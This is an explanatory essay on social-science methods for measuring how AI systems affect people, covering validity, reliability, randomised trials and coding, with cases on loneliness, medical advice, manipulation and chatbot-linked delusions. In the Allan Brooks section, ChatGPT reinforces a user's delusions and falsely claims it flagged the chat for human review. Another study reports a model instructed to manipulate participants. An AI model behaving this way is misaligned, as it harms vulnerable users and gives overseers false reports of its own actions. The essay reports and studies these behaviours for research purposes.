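# Measuring How AI Systems Affect People: Methods from Social Science and How Developers Have Used or Neglected Them

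## Why effects on people have to be studied with people

The human impact of an AI system is any change in a person's state, behaviour or circumstances that comes from using the system or living with its effects. Changes in loneliness, skill at a task or political opinion all count, as does a decision to see a doctor. Researchers study these changes with social science methods, including surveys, experiments, interviews, observation and records of use. In most tests of AI systems, a tester instead gives a model prompts and scores its responses. These tests are easy to repeat and can show whether a model gets a sum right or will write an insult on request, but not whether a month of daily chatbot conversation makes people lonelier.

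Psychologists at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested a two-week version of that question on 296 first-semester students. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), some texted every day with a student they did not know. Others chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to act like a caring friend, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Li (2025) notes in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* that the researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

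The bot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so anyone grading the transcripts for warmth would probably have preferred it. Yet only the students who texted a person came out less lonely. Sam did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, although students reported less negative mood after chatting with it than after journaling. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they get to look after someone else, and students did respond in kind more often to a person than to the bot. If this guess is right, the benefit depends partly on what the student does, which can't be measured by scoring the chatbot's messages.

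An AI system's effects on people depend on the user, the context and the course of the interaction, as Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC study, points out that students have plenty of people around them, and that a chatbot might do more for isolated older people. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for 21 days. The 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). But participants with a stronger desire for company tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings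 with other people.

Effects can also change over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 2,028 British adults a chatbot to talk to every weekday for four weeks, and varied how hard it tried to befriend them. After the first conversation, people rated the befriending versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The timing of a user's messages can also change what they mean. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who shows signs of mental distress ten times. Within one conversation, this may be curiosity, but over ten weekly sessions it may point to something more serious, and a tester who reads one reply at a time cannot tell which it is.

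### Capability, behaviour and impact

A system's capability is what it can do when a tester sets it a task. Its behaviour is what it actually does in conversation, such as flattering, refusing or asking a question back, and how often it does so. Its impact is what changes in the person using it. Any one of these can be a poor guide to the others.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to three language models. Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Then 1,298 people in the UK worked through the same scenarios. Some used one of the models, and the others used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without a model had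 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out part of the information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. All three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and a newer one might ask users better questions. Testing this would take another experiment with people, because neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures.

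A model's behaviour is closer to its impact on people than its capabilities are, but it can also mislead. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. A model tried to persuade people to favour a policy position, an investment or a health supplement. Some participants talked to a version instructed to manipulate them, others talked to a version with the same hidden goal but no such instructions, and a third group read cards with one-sided arguments. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% of the second's. On most measures, both versions influenced people more than the cards did, and the researchers found no significant difference between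 the two versions.

A count of manipulative replies would therefore have rated one version more than three times worse than the other, although their effects on people did not detectably differ. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less belief change. The policy result did not hold for investments, where the manipulative version strengthened people's existing leanings more often. Akbulut and colleagues also hold that an attempt to manipulate someone wrongs that person whether or not it works, which is a good reason to keep counting attempts even where the count does not predict their effect.

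Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) drew this distinction for AI safety in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, which proposed three layers of evaluation: capability (which includes behaviour), human interaction and systemic impact. In their example of misinformation, testers can count a model's false statements, but whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and how clearly the application labels its output. Whether public knowledge suffers depends on factors such as fact-checkers and authoritative institutions.

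Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, attribute the gap to testers mostly examining single exchanges, assuming one universal user, and scoring outputs when the harm occurs in the user. They think output tests work well for toxic or illegal text, where the text itself is the problem. For other harms, they say testers can look for a behaviour alone, but only after experiments with people have linked it to an effect. The mixed results on manipulation suggest that some plausible warning signs will not predict an effect. ImpactBench scores how ten models behave in 48,540 conversations with simulated users, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that evaluators must ultimately relate such behaviour to outcomes in real people.

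### The vocabulary of measurement

Loneliness is a *construct*, a quality that researchers infer from its signs because nobody can observe it directly. An *instrument* is the procedure that turns those signs into a measurement. The UBC researchers used the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire about experiences such as feeling left out or lacking companionship.

An instrument has *reliability* if it gives the same result when what it measures has not changed. If a student scores as very lonely on Monday and not at all lonely on Tuesday, after an uneventful night, the questionnaire is unreliable. *Validity* is the extent to which evidence supports reading the score as a measurement of the construct. A reliable count of evenings spent alone is easy to get, but it would be a poor measure of loneliness in someone who likes being alone. AI testing has often been lax on this point. In a review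 of 445 benchmarks, cited by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 21.7% did not define what they were supposed to measure, and only 16.0% included any statistical test of the benchmark's own properties.

The UCLA scale relies on *self-report*, which is what people say about themselves, while a *behavioural measure* records what they do. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues let participants choose whether to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took some extra time. The 44% who did had reported much more sadness when conversations ended than those who did not.

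A *control group* goes without the treatment under study and so shows what would have happened anyway. The journal-writers were the control group for Sam. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with no chatbot-free group, so the slight fall in loneliness it found might have come from holidays or the time of year. In a *randomised experiment*, chance decides who gets which treatment. If students could choose between Sam and the journal, the loneliest might all choose Sam, and the groups would differ before the study began. Assigning students by coin toss prevents this. The groups can still differ by chance, but these differences shrink as the groups grow.

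Questionnaires use different scales, so researchers often state effects in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how much people's scores typically vary from the average. Suppose loneliness scores average 45 points with a standard deviation of 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people score between 35 and 55. A treatment that lowers the average by 2 points has an effect of 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 SD.

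Any such figure comes from a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% *confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. Kirk and colleagues compared their befriending chatbots with the reserved ones on social health, a combined score for loneliness and social connection. The difference was 0.04 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference. They are not easily compatible with a large difference, since even 0.10 SD would be a single point on the imaginary questionnaire above. The comparison does not show whether either kind of chatbot is better or worse than no chatbot.

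### Human judgement inside the training process

Kirk and colleagues argue that the fading appeal of their friendlier chatbots also reveals a problem with training data. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of single interactions, when the friendly versions look best, so the data miss how people's tastes change over a month. Irving and Askell had made the general argument years earlier in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), when both worked at OpenAI.

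"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" starts from the premise that human values are too complicated to write down as simple rules. Developers can instead ask people many questions about which action or answer is better, train a model on the replies, and then train the AI system to do what that model rates highly. If people always answered well, the remaining difficulties would be in machine learning. But people have biases, lack expertise, can follow only so much reasoning, and give different answers when the same question is worded differently. A system that learns from their answers also learns from their errors. Building such a system therefore requires experiments on people to find out how good their answers are and which ways of asking improve them.

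Irving and Askell examined this problem in debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that telling the truth will be the best way to win. That may be so with a careful judge, but a judge who likes to hear prejudices confirmed may pick the system that panders to them. Irving and Askell guessed that debate improves on a judge's own reasoning when the judge's ability is above some threshold and makes it worse when it is below, but they did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

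In 2019 AI systems were far from able to hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters. In one prototype, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. One tells the truth and the other lies, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. In informal play the honest debater usually won. In an expert debate on theoretical computer science, the honest debater lost because the lay judge had misunderstood the question and the debater never noticed. In a second expert debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the honest side.

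These were anecdotes, as Irving and Askell acknowledge. They also worry that people may be worse liars than a trained AI, in which case honesty could win in experiments with human debaters but lose once AIs do the debating. A lack of articulate models is no longer a reason to use human stand-ins, since the model that Akbulut and colleagues tested argued well enough to change people's beliefs. Developers still have to study people to find out whether human judges are good enough.

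OpenAI said in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), its announcement of the paper, that it planned to hire social scientists to work on this full time. Several of its researchers had already helped organise a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences.

The paper's title is broader than its call for social scientists, according to *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, an essay by a computational cognitive scientist who fits the job description. The essay describes the paper as a call for people with roughly doctoral training who run quantitative experiments, write code and know some machine learning, and puts the number of such openings at perhaps zero to two a year. An applicant for a similar post at DeepMind told the essay's author that the early stages of the application covered neural networks and coding, with no questions about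 research on human subjects.

Irving and Askell named a wider range of fields, including economics, political science and law. But the experiments they describe call for the specialist, and the objection seems right for those. It is weaker for measuring human impact in general, which also requires interviewing users, drawing a sample that represents a population, and defining terms like "dependence" before measuring them.

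### The steps of a measurement project

Few projects include every step below, and many go back and forth between them.

1. Decide which effects to look for, good and bad, and define each closely enough to measure it; a four-level framework, running from the loose idea to the individual score, helps to order this work.
2. Choose or write the survey questions, and decide whom to ask.
3. Add measures of what people do, to set beside what they say.
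4. Where it is feasible and ethical, let chance decide who gets which version of the system, and compare the groups.
5. Where it is not, compare groups by other means and allow for the ways in which they differed from the start.
6. Search records of real conversations for signs of harm and benefit.
7. Check how far simulated users and automated judges can take the place of people.
8. Weigh the results against product tests and user ratings, and decide whether to release the system, change it or hold it back.
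9. Publish the evidence, including the unwelcome part, and claim no more than it supports.

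## Deciding which effects to look for and defining them

Researchers can only measure an effect that somebody has thought of. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation on ChatGPT, but nobody was searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company learned of the problem in March, when users began emailing its chief executive, Sam Altman. They said the chatbot understood them better than anyone ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Because the emails were positive, a team that read only complaints would have missed them.

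### Finding effects nobody had listed

There had been earlier hints. In 2020, the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology. When it began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote in online forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the company's model about suicide and eating disorders and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. In 2024, outside testers of ChatGPT's new humanlike voice told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended.

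The voice feature prompted OpenAI's first research on its users' emotional wellbeing, which included the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. Voice made no difference, and the people who used ChatGPT most fared worst. The testers' goodbyes were still a good reason to study attachment, even though the voice apparently didn't matter. Expert testers can also sense a problem before they can measure it, as some at OpenAI did with a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model.

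People with delusions seldom report them as a problem, so relatives and doctors may notice first. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatry researcher in Denmark, has heard from chatbot users, and especially their relatives, since 2023, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He wants mental health professionals to publish case reports (detailed accounts of individual patients) with the patients' consent. In January 2026, The New York Times published the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. Most were negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026).

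### A million words from one user

Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks of 2025 in a paranoid spiral with ChatGPT. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break out of it (Fortune, 2025). With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the transcript, which is more than a million words long. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts how ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self proved he could not die.

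Adler also found that ChatGPT had falsely promised Brooks help, a harm that someone testing whether a model encourages delusions would probably not check for. Once Brooks understood what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had marked the chat for human review as a serious incident, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, offering his full transcripts, and received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. The support team's reply shows another weakness of relying on complaints to discover harms, since complaints only work if someone who can act on them reads them.

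Adler ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had built with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Futurism, they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness. These figures need to be compared with figures from ordinary conversations. If ChatGPT agreed as often in those, the percentages would do little to explain what went wrong for Brooks.

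### What cases can and cannot show

One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that an effect never happens. A transcript can also show how the effect happens, including who first raised an idea and what the chatbot did when the user had doubts. But even many cases can't show how often the effect happens, or whether the people involved would have been well without the chatbot.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Then 80,000 ChatGPT users would have one that year anyway, and some of them would talk to ChatGPT about it. The reported cases could be coincidences, or a small part of a much larger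 number that ChatGPT did cause. Coincidence is hard to believe in a case like Brooks's, where ChatGPT built up the delusion over weeks, but we can't use such a case to estimate the effect on other users.

News reports are a particularly uneven source of cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases, and only four of the articles mentioned any alternative explanation for what had happened. Of the 61 articles with a clearly coded outcome, 35 described a suicide, but a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times in these figures. Many of the articles also covered lawsuits, and families are more likely to sue over a death than over less serious harm. A separate 2026 review from Northeastern University London and King's College London, described in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies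 Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026), links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and self-harm. It also lists possible benefits, such as a short-term fall in loneliness. Such a list helps researchers decide what to measure, but it doesn't show which effects are common.

Health records come closer to giving a rate because researchers know how many patients' records they searched. A Danish team screened the records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness, according to Fortune (2026). The team found 181 notes about chatbot use in the records of 126 patients, and two people read all the notes. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that the notes described potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients, including worsened delusions in 11.

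Dividing 38 by 54,000 (0.07%) doesn't give the share of patients whom chatbots harmed, because a note exists only if the patient brought up the chatbot or the clinician asked about it. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the number of such notes is rising and that the team thinks it has found only a small fraction of cases. Some of the rise may come from clinicians asking more often. The notes also don't show whether chatbots made people's delusions worse or whether people talked to chatbots more as their delusions got worse.

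### Interviews with tens of thousands of people

Complaints and case reports mostly come from people who already think something has gone wrong. Open interviews, in which a researcher asks broad questions and follows up on the answers, can bring out effects that people have never thought to report. Because interviewing takes a lot of time, Anthropic (2025) had its chatbot, Claude, do it. Researchers and Claude first plan the questions. Claude then interviews each person by text for 10 to 15 minutes, and the researchers analyse the transcripts with AI tools. In the first test, Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals from crowdwork platforms, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs.

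For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview. The 80,508 people who accepted lived in 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 16% mentioned emotional support as a benefit of AI and 12% mentioned emotional dependence as a harm. People who valued the support were three times as likely as others to fear the dependence. One interviewee in South Korea had talked to Claude instead of to a friend when their friendship was strained, and lost the friend. A loneliness questionnaire might have detected the result, but not how it came about.

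The stories from these interviews are more useful than the percentages. Everyone interviewed was an active Claude user who volunteered, and a sample of 80,000 volunteers can be as unrepresentative as one of 800. The interviewer asked about hopes before fears and did not ask everyone about dependence, so the 12% who mentioned it are the people who thought of it. Of that 12%, 5 percentage points were people who had seen dependence in themselves or others, and the rest expected it in future. Anthropic also warned, after the first test, that people may answer an AI interviewer differently from a human one.

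A single interview shows little about how someone is changing. For later rounds, Anthropic has told participants that it may compare their answers across interviews and combine them with summaries of how they use Claude.

### Turning text into numbers

Researchers *code* the text of interviews and chats to count what people say in them. They write a guide that defines each category, or code, with examples, and then coders mark which codes apply to each text.

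Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, coded the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Five researchers read samples and noted what struck them, with help from a psychiatrist on the team. They then drafted 53 codes and cut them to 28 over several rounds of trial coding, rewriting definitions where the coders disagreed. One code marks messages in which users express suicidal thoughts, and another marks messages in which chatbots claim to be conscious or have feelings. The logs contained 391,562 messages, so the researchers had a language model apply the codes, showing it each message with the three before it.

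They checked the model by coding 560 messages themselves. The model matched the majority of human coders 77.9% of the time. This percentage is hard to judge on its own because even people who code at random will agree on some texts.

Suppose two coders look for signs of emotional dependence in 1,000 messages. Each marks 100 messages, or 10%, and they agree on 900, or 90%. But if both had picked their 100 messages at random, the chance of both marking a given message would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The chance of both leaving it unmarked would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They would therefore agree on 82% of messages by luck alone. *Cohen's kappa* takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

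kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example the coders disagree on 100 messages. Each marked 50 that the other did not, and both marked another 50, so when one coder sees dependence, the other does only half the time. A coder who marked nothing would also agree with a colleague on 90% of the messages, but with a kappa of 0. Figures such as the 84.3% agreement between people and Claude that Anthropic reported for sorting emotional conversations by type are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each type was.

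Moore and colleagues report a kappa of 0.566 between the model and the human majority, and a Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two coders, of 0.613 among the human coders. The model agreed with the majority nearly as well as the coders agreed with one another. For the most sensitive codes, two researchers still read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. This check removed false alarms but did not recover messages the model had missed, so the true numbers may be higher.

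Coders can also agree with each other and be wrong. If they all mistake role-play for sincere belief, a problem that Moore and colleagues struggled with, kappa will be high but the count will be too large.

Across thousands of coded conversations, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have both talked longer and expressed more romantic interest. The researchers also left out logs with no sign of delusions, so they can't say what sets these 19 people apart from other heavy users.

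### From a loose idea to a score

Before comparing two figures, researchers need to know that they measure the same thing. OpenAI looked for signs of attachment in conversations and estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of its users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Anthropic counted the interviewees who raised emotional dependence as a worry, and found that 12% did. Because the two companies measured different things, the higher figure doesn't show that Claude makes people more dependent.

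In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) propose four levels for getting from an idea to a number, adapted from a 2001 framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier.

1. The *background concept* is everything that people might mean by a term.
2. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, together with the indicators that researchers will look for and a rule for combining them.
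3. The *measurement instruments* are the questionnaires, coding guides or classifiers that score those indicators.
4. The *measurements* are the resulting scores.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. A team might limit this to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then list patterns to count, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. It would do this before choosing coders and writing a guide for them. Members of those groups could then object, without reading any code, that the list leaves out slurs or calling disabled people "inspirational".

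Machine-learning researchers often build a test for a concept without first defining the concept precisely. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both relied on crowdworkers and defined a stereotype only loosely, so each worker had to decide whether a true generalisation counts as one, and their decisions may have differed.

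### Defining emotional dependence

Some clinicians see emotional dependence on a chatbot as a form of addiction. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a paper about people losing access to AI mental health tools, lists the signs: preoccupation, loss of control, tolerance (needing more), withdrawal, and continued use despite harm. Nine articles covered by *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* make a similar comparison. But the AI-DICE paper also describes the distress of losing access as possible grief, which may be a normal response to losing a source of support.

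These views lead to opposite conclusions about the same people. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, which flattered users less than the previous model, some users felt they had lost a friend. If dependence is an addiction, their distress was withdrawal and the old model had harmed them. But if they were grieving, the old model may have been doing them good, and removing it may have caused the harm.

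Hudon's coders defined dependence more loosely. They recorded how intensively people used a chatbot as "daily", "multiple hours per day" or "emotionally dependent", which treats dependence as the highest level of use. But someone can use a chatbot all day to write software without feeling anything for it, and a person who talks to one for only ten minutes a night may be unable to sleep without doing so.

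Suppose a research team defines emotional dependence as reliance on a chatbot for emotional needs to a degree that causes distress or crowds out other sources of support. It might choose these indicators:

| Indicator | Part of the definition | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Turning to the chatbot first when upset | Reliance | May be sensible at 3 a.m., when nobody else is awake |
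| Distress when the chatbot is unavailable or changes | Distress | Misses people who have never lost access; may count ordinary grief |
| Failed attempts to cut down | Distress | Misses people who see no reason to cut down |
| Confiding in friends and family less than before | Crowding out | Misses people who had nobody to confide in; may be due to a move or a bereavement |

The team's definition covers distress and lost support but not physical health, so it leaves out lost sleep. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on how harm from chatbots develops over days or weeks, mentions lost sleep alongside compulsive use and withdrawal from other people. If a clinician wanted it included, as one might, the team would have to change the definition rather than just add a survey question.

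It also needs a rule for combining the indicators. The definition requires reliance together with either distress or crowding out, so an average would be misleading. Suppose each indicator is scored from 0 to 4. Someone who always turns to the chatbot first and has stopped confiding in friends, but is happy about it, scores 4, 0, 0 and 4. Someone who is middling on all four indicators scores 2 on each. Both average 2, but only the first person clearly fits the definition. Requiring at least 3 on reliance and at least 3 on one of the others would tell them apart.

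Engineers alone shouldn't make these choices. One of Anthropic's interviewees turned to Claude after her mother's death because she had no friends or family to confide in. She had no such support for Claude to displace, and she may well object to a definition that treats her reliance as a problem. A worried relative may object that the definition is too lenient. Current and former heavy users, their families and clinicians should all have a say, as should people whose illness or work keeps them isolated. The company that makes the chatbot should not decide alone, because it has an interest in the outcome. For example, a definition that required distress would exclude contented heavy users, who may be its best customers.

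The team must also decide whose dependence to measure. To estimate how common dependence is, it needs a random sample of all users. To find out how to help people who are already in trouble, it would do better to seek out heavy users. In either case it has to follow individuals over time, since "less than before" can only be judged against an earlier measurement. To protect users' privacy, an Anthropic study of emotional conversations looked only at groups of conversations, which made dependence difficult to study, according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025).

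### Seven kinds of validity evidence

Once the team has a definition, it can choose an instrument, such as an existing questionnaire on dependence or a new one. It then has to check that the instrument is valid. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence for validity, and the team could look for each of them.

- *Face validity* is whether the definition and the questions look reasonable. The team shows them to former heavy users, who might point out that nothing asks about hiding chats from a partner.
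- *Content validity* is whether the definition covers the important parts of the idea, and whether the questions and scoring follow the definition. Clinicians and users match every question to a part of the definition and look for gaps. A programmer checks that the software applies the agreed rule and does not simply take an average.
- *Convergent validity* is whether the scores resemble those from a trusted measure of the same or a similar thing. Psychologists interview 200 people and rate their dependence without seeing their questionnaire scores, and the team compares the two.
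- *Discriminant validity* is whether the scores differ from measures of different things. If programmers who use a chatbot all day for code score as highly as people who confide in one all day, the questionnaire is measuring hours of use.
- *Hypothesis validity* is whether the scores fit what researchers already know. Members of a support group for people harmed by chatbots should score higher than people who only use one for spreadsheets.
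- *Predictive validity* is whether the scores predict something that is not among the indicators. The team checks whether people with high scores in January are more likely to have sought professional help over their chatbot use by June.
- *Consequential validity* concerns what the measurement does to people. If a company plans to limit access for high scorers, the team tries this with a small group first, to see whether they lose support they needed or learn to hide their feelings.

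A test can fail for more than one reason. If the psychologists' ratings don't match the questionnaire, the questions may be bad, or the psychologists may have been thinking of addiction. Giving them the team's written definition and repeating the comparison would help rule out the second explanation. There is no fixed pass mark, but Wallach and colleagues say the standard should be higher when more depends on the result. They also say researchers must check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. For example, a questionnaire that works for adults might fail for teenagers.

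### The objection that this takes too long

Product teams may feel they cannot spend months on a definition when the next version of the chatbot is due in weeks. Wallach and colleagues respond to several complaints of this kind, which they say come from real conversations. One person says they already think about their assumptions and asks why they need to go through "this whole rigmarole". Wallach and colleagues answer that writing the assumptions down should then be easy, and that it lets other people check them. Another person says they already test instruments against labelled data. Wallach and colleagues reply that this covers only one narrow kind of validity, and that the labels may themselves rest on an unclear definition.

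Wallach and colleagues say that people who lack the time, budget or desire to talk to social scientists can still use the framework. They add that consulting them is probably a good idea when the stakes are high, and is most useful when settling the definition and checking validity. They accept that getting the field to change its habits will take a lot of work, but think this is true of any serious improvement.

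The answer about time is the least convincing, because Wallach and colleagues do not estimate how long the process takes, and checking validity again in each new context means repeating part of it. They argue from examples and do not test whether teams that use the framework produce better measurements. They also acknowledge that better measurements do not automatically lead to better decisions.

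But some steps take much longer than others. A team could write a definition and show it to a dozen users and clinicians within a week or two, while finding out whether scores predict who seeks help takes months. The team can do the quick checks before it first uses the questionnaire and report results from the slower ones as they come in. It also doesn't have to start again with every release. If the definition and the questions stay the same, it can compare dependence among users of the new and old versions.

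## Designing a survey: scales, questions and samples

If a team measures emotional dependence with a single question, such as "How dependent are you on this chatbot?", it can't tell real differences between users from differences in how they interpret or answer the question. Some people would think of their feelings and others of their work, and a few would tick the middle box to finish the survey sooner. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) point out in *Perceived System Predictability* that studies of how people judge AI explanations typically rely on untested questions of this kind, which may work well but have no evidence to support them.

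Researchers usually ask each person several questions about the same construct and average the answers. Each question or statement is an *item*, and the items together with their scoring rule form a *scale*. Someone who misreads one item probably won't misread the others in the same direction, so the errors partly cancel out. Several items can also cover a definition that includes distress, failed attempts to cut down and neglected friends, which a single question could hardly do.

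### Working out reliability

If items measure the same thing, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. A *correlation* expresses how closely two sets of scores go together, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfect), or to −1 if one falls as the other rises. *Cronbach's alpha* estimates a scale's reliability from the correlations among its items. In its standardised form, with k items and an average correlation of r between them:

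alpha = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For eight items with an average correlation of 0.4:

alpha = (8 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.4) = 3.2 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 0.84

Two such items would give an alpha of 0.57, and four would give 0.73. Sixteen would give 0.91, so doubling the length of an eight-item scale adds only 0.07. Researchers commonly accept an alpha of 0.7 or more, but above about 0.95 they start to suspect that the items repeat each other. For example, "I feel lonely" and "I am lonely" would correlate almost perfectly, but the second adds nothing to the first.

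Low reliability hides real relationships. Suppose the true correlation between loneliness and time spent with a chatbot is 0.30. The loneliness scale has a reliability of 0.84, but people's guesses about their own chatbot use have a reliability of only 0.5. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the researchers can expect to see:

0.30 × √(0.84 × 0.5) ≈ 0.30 × 0.65 ≈ 0.19

Researchers would need about 2.4 times as many participants to detect a correlation of 0.19 as to detect one of 0.30. A company that finds only a weak link between chatbot use and loneliness may have asked a bad question about use. But if people in a low mood exaggerate both their loneliness and their chatbot use, the correlation will look too strong.

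Differences between unreliable scores can also be mistaken for real change. Suppose a company picks out the users with the highest dependence scores. Some scored high partly because they misread a question or were having a bad day, so the group's next scores will tend to be lower even if nobody has become less dependent. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. In the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, people who began with high dependence tended to score lower at the end, and the researchers give regression to the mean as a possible reason.

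### Building a scale

In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how much people feel an AI system shares their values, goals and preferences. They collected 1,429 items from existing questionnaires on topics such as teamwork and cooperation. They reworded the items to fit any AI system, partly with a language model's help, and cut duplicates and irrelevant items, leaving 274. Seven experts rated each item's relevance from 1 to 4, and the researchers kept the 106 items that averaged above 2.5.

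About 600 people then watched or read one of six scenes and rated all 106 items. One scene showed a self-driving car, and another showed a care robot enforcing health goals against its user's will. After removing careless answers, the researchers ran a *factor analysis*, which finds groups of items that people answer in similar ways. Each group may reflect a separate underlying quality.

Deciding how many groups the items form takes judgement. Two standard rules suggested eight and six, but Hegemann and colleagues chose two because a plot of the results levelled off after the second. They named one group "value understanding", with items such as whether the system can put itself in the user's shoes, and the other "value manifestation", with items such as whether it led the user away from what they wanted. They dropped items that fitted neither group well or fitted both, which left 15.

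The grouping might have been a fluke of those particular answers, so the researchers tested it on 259 new people and dropped two more items. Alpha was 0.905 for the five remaining items on manifestation and 0.890 for the eight on understanding. Solving the alpha formula for the average correlation between items gives about 0.66 and 0.50. The shorter set is slightly more reliable because its items correlate more strongly with each other.

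The new scale was then compared with existing ones. People who felt that a system shared their values also tended to trust it, with correlations of 0.64 for manifestation and 0.60 for understanding, and to find it less creepy (−0.54 and −0.45). A general liking for technology correlated only weakly with the new scale (0.17 and 0.11). A correlation with trust close to 1 would have meant that the new scale was just measuring trust. The scale also distinguished between good and bad performances, for example between a travel assistant that planned a trip to London in England and one that chose London, Ontario, by mistake.

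Alpha comes from a single sitting, so it can't show whether scores hold steady over time. To check that, researchers give the same people the same scale again, usually a few weeks later. Hegemann and colleagues skipped this *retest* because they see the feeling as a response to an interaction rather than a lasting trait. But participants were judging fixed scenes, so the researchers could have shown them the same scene again two weeks later. Their reason would be a good one if participants had been using a live system that behaved differently each time.

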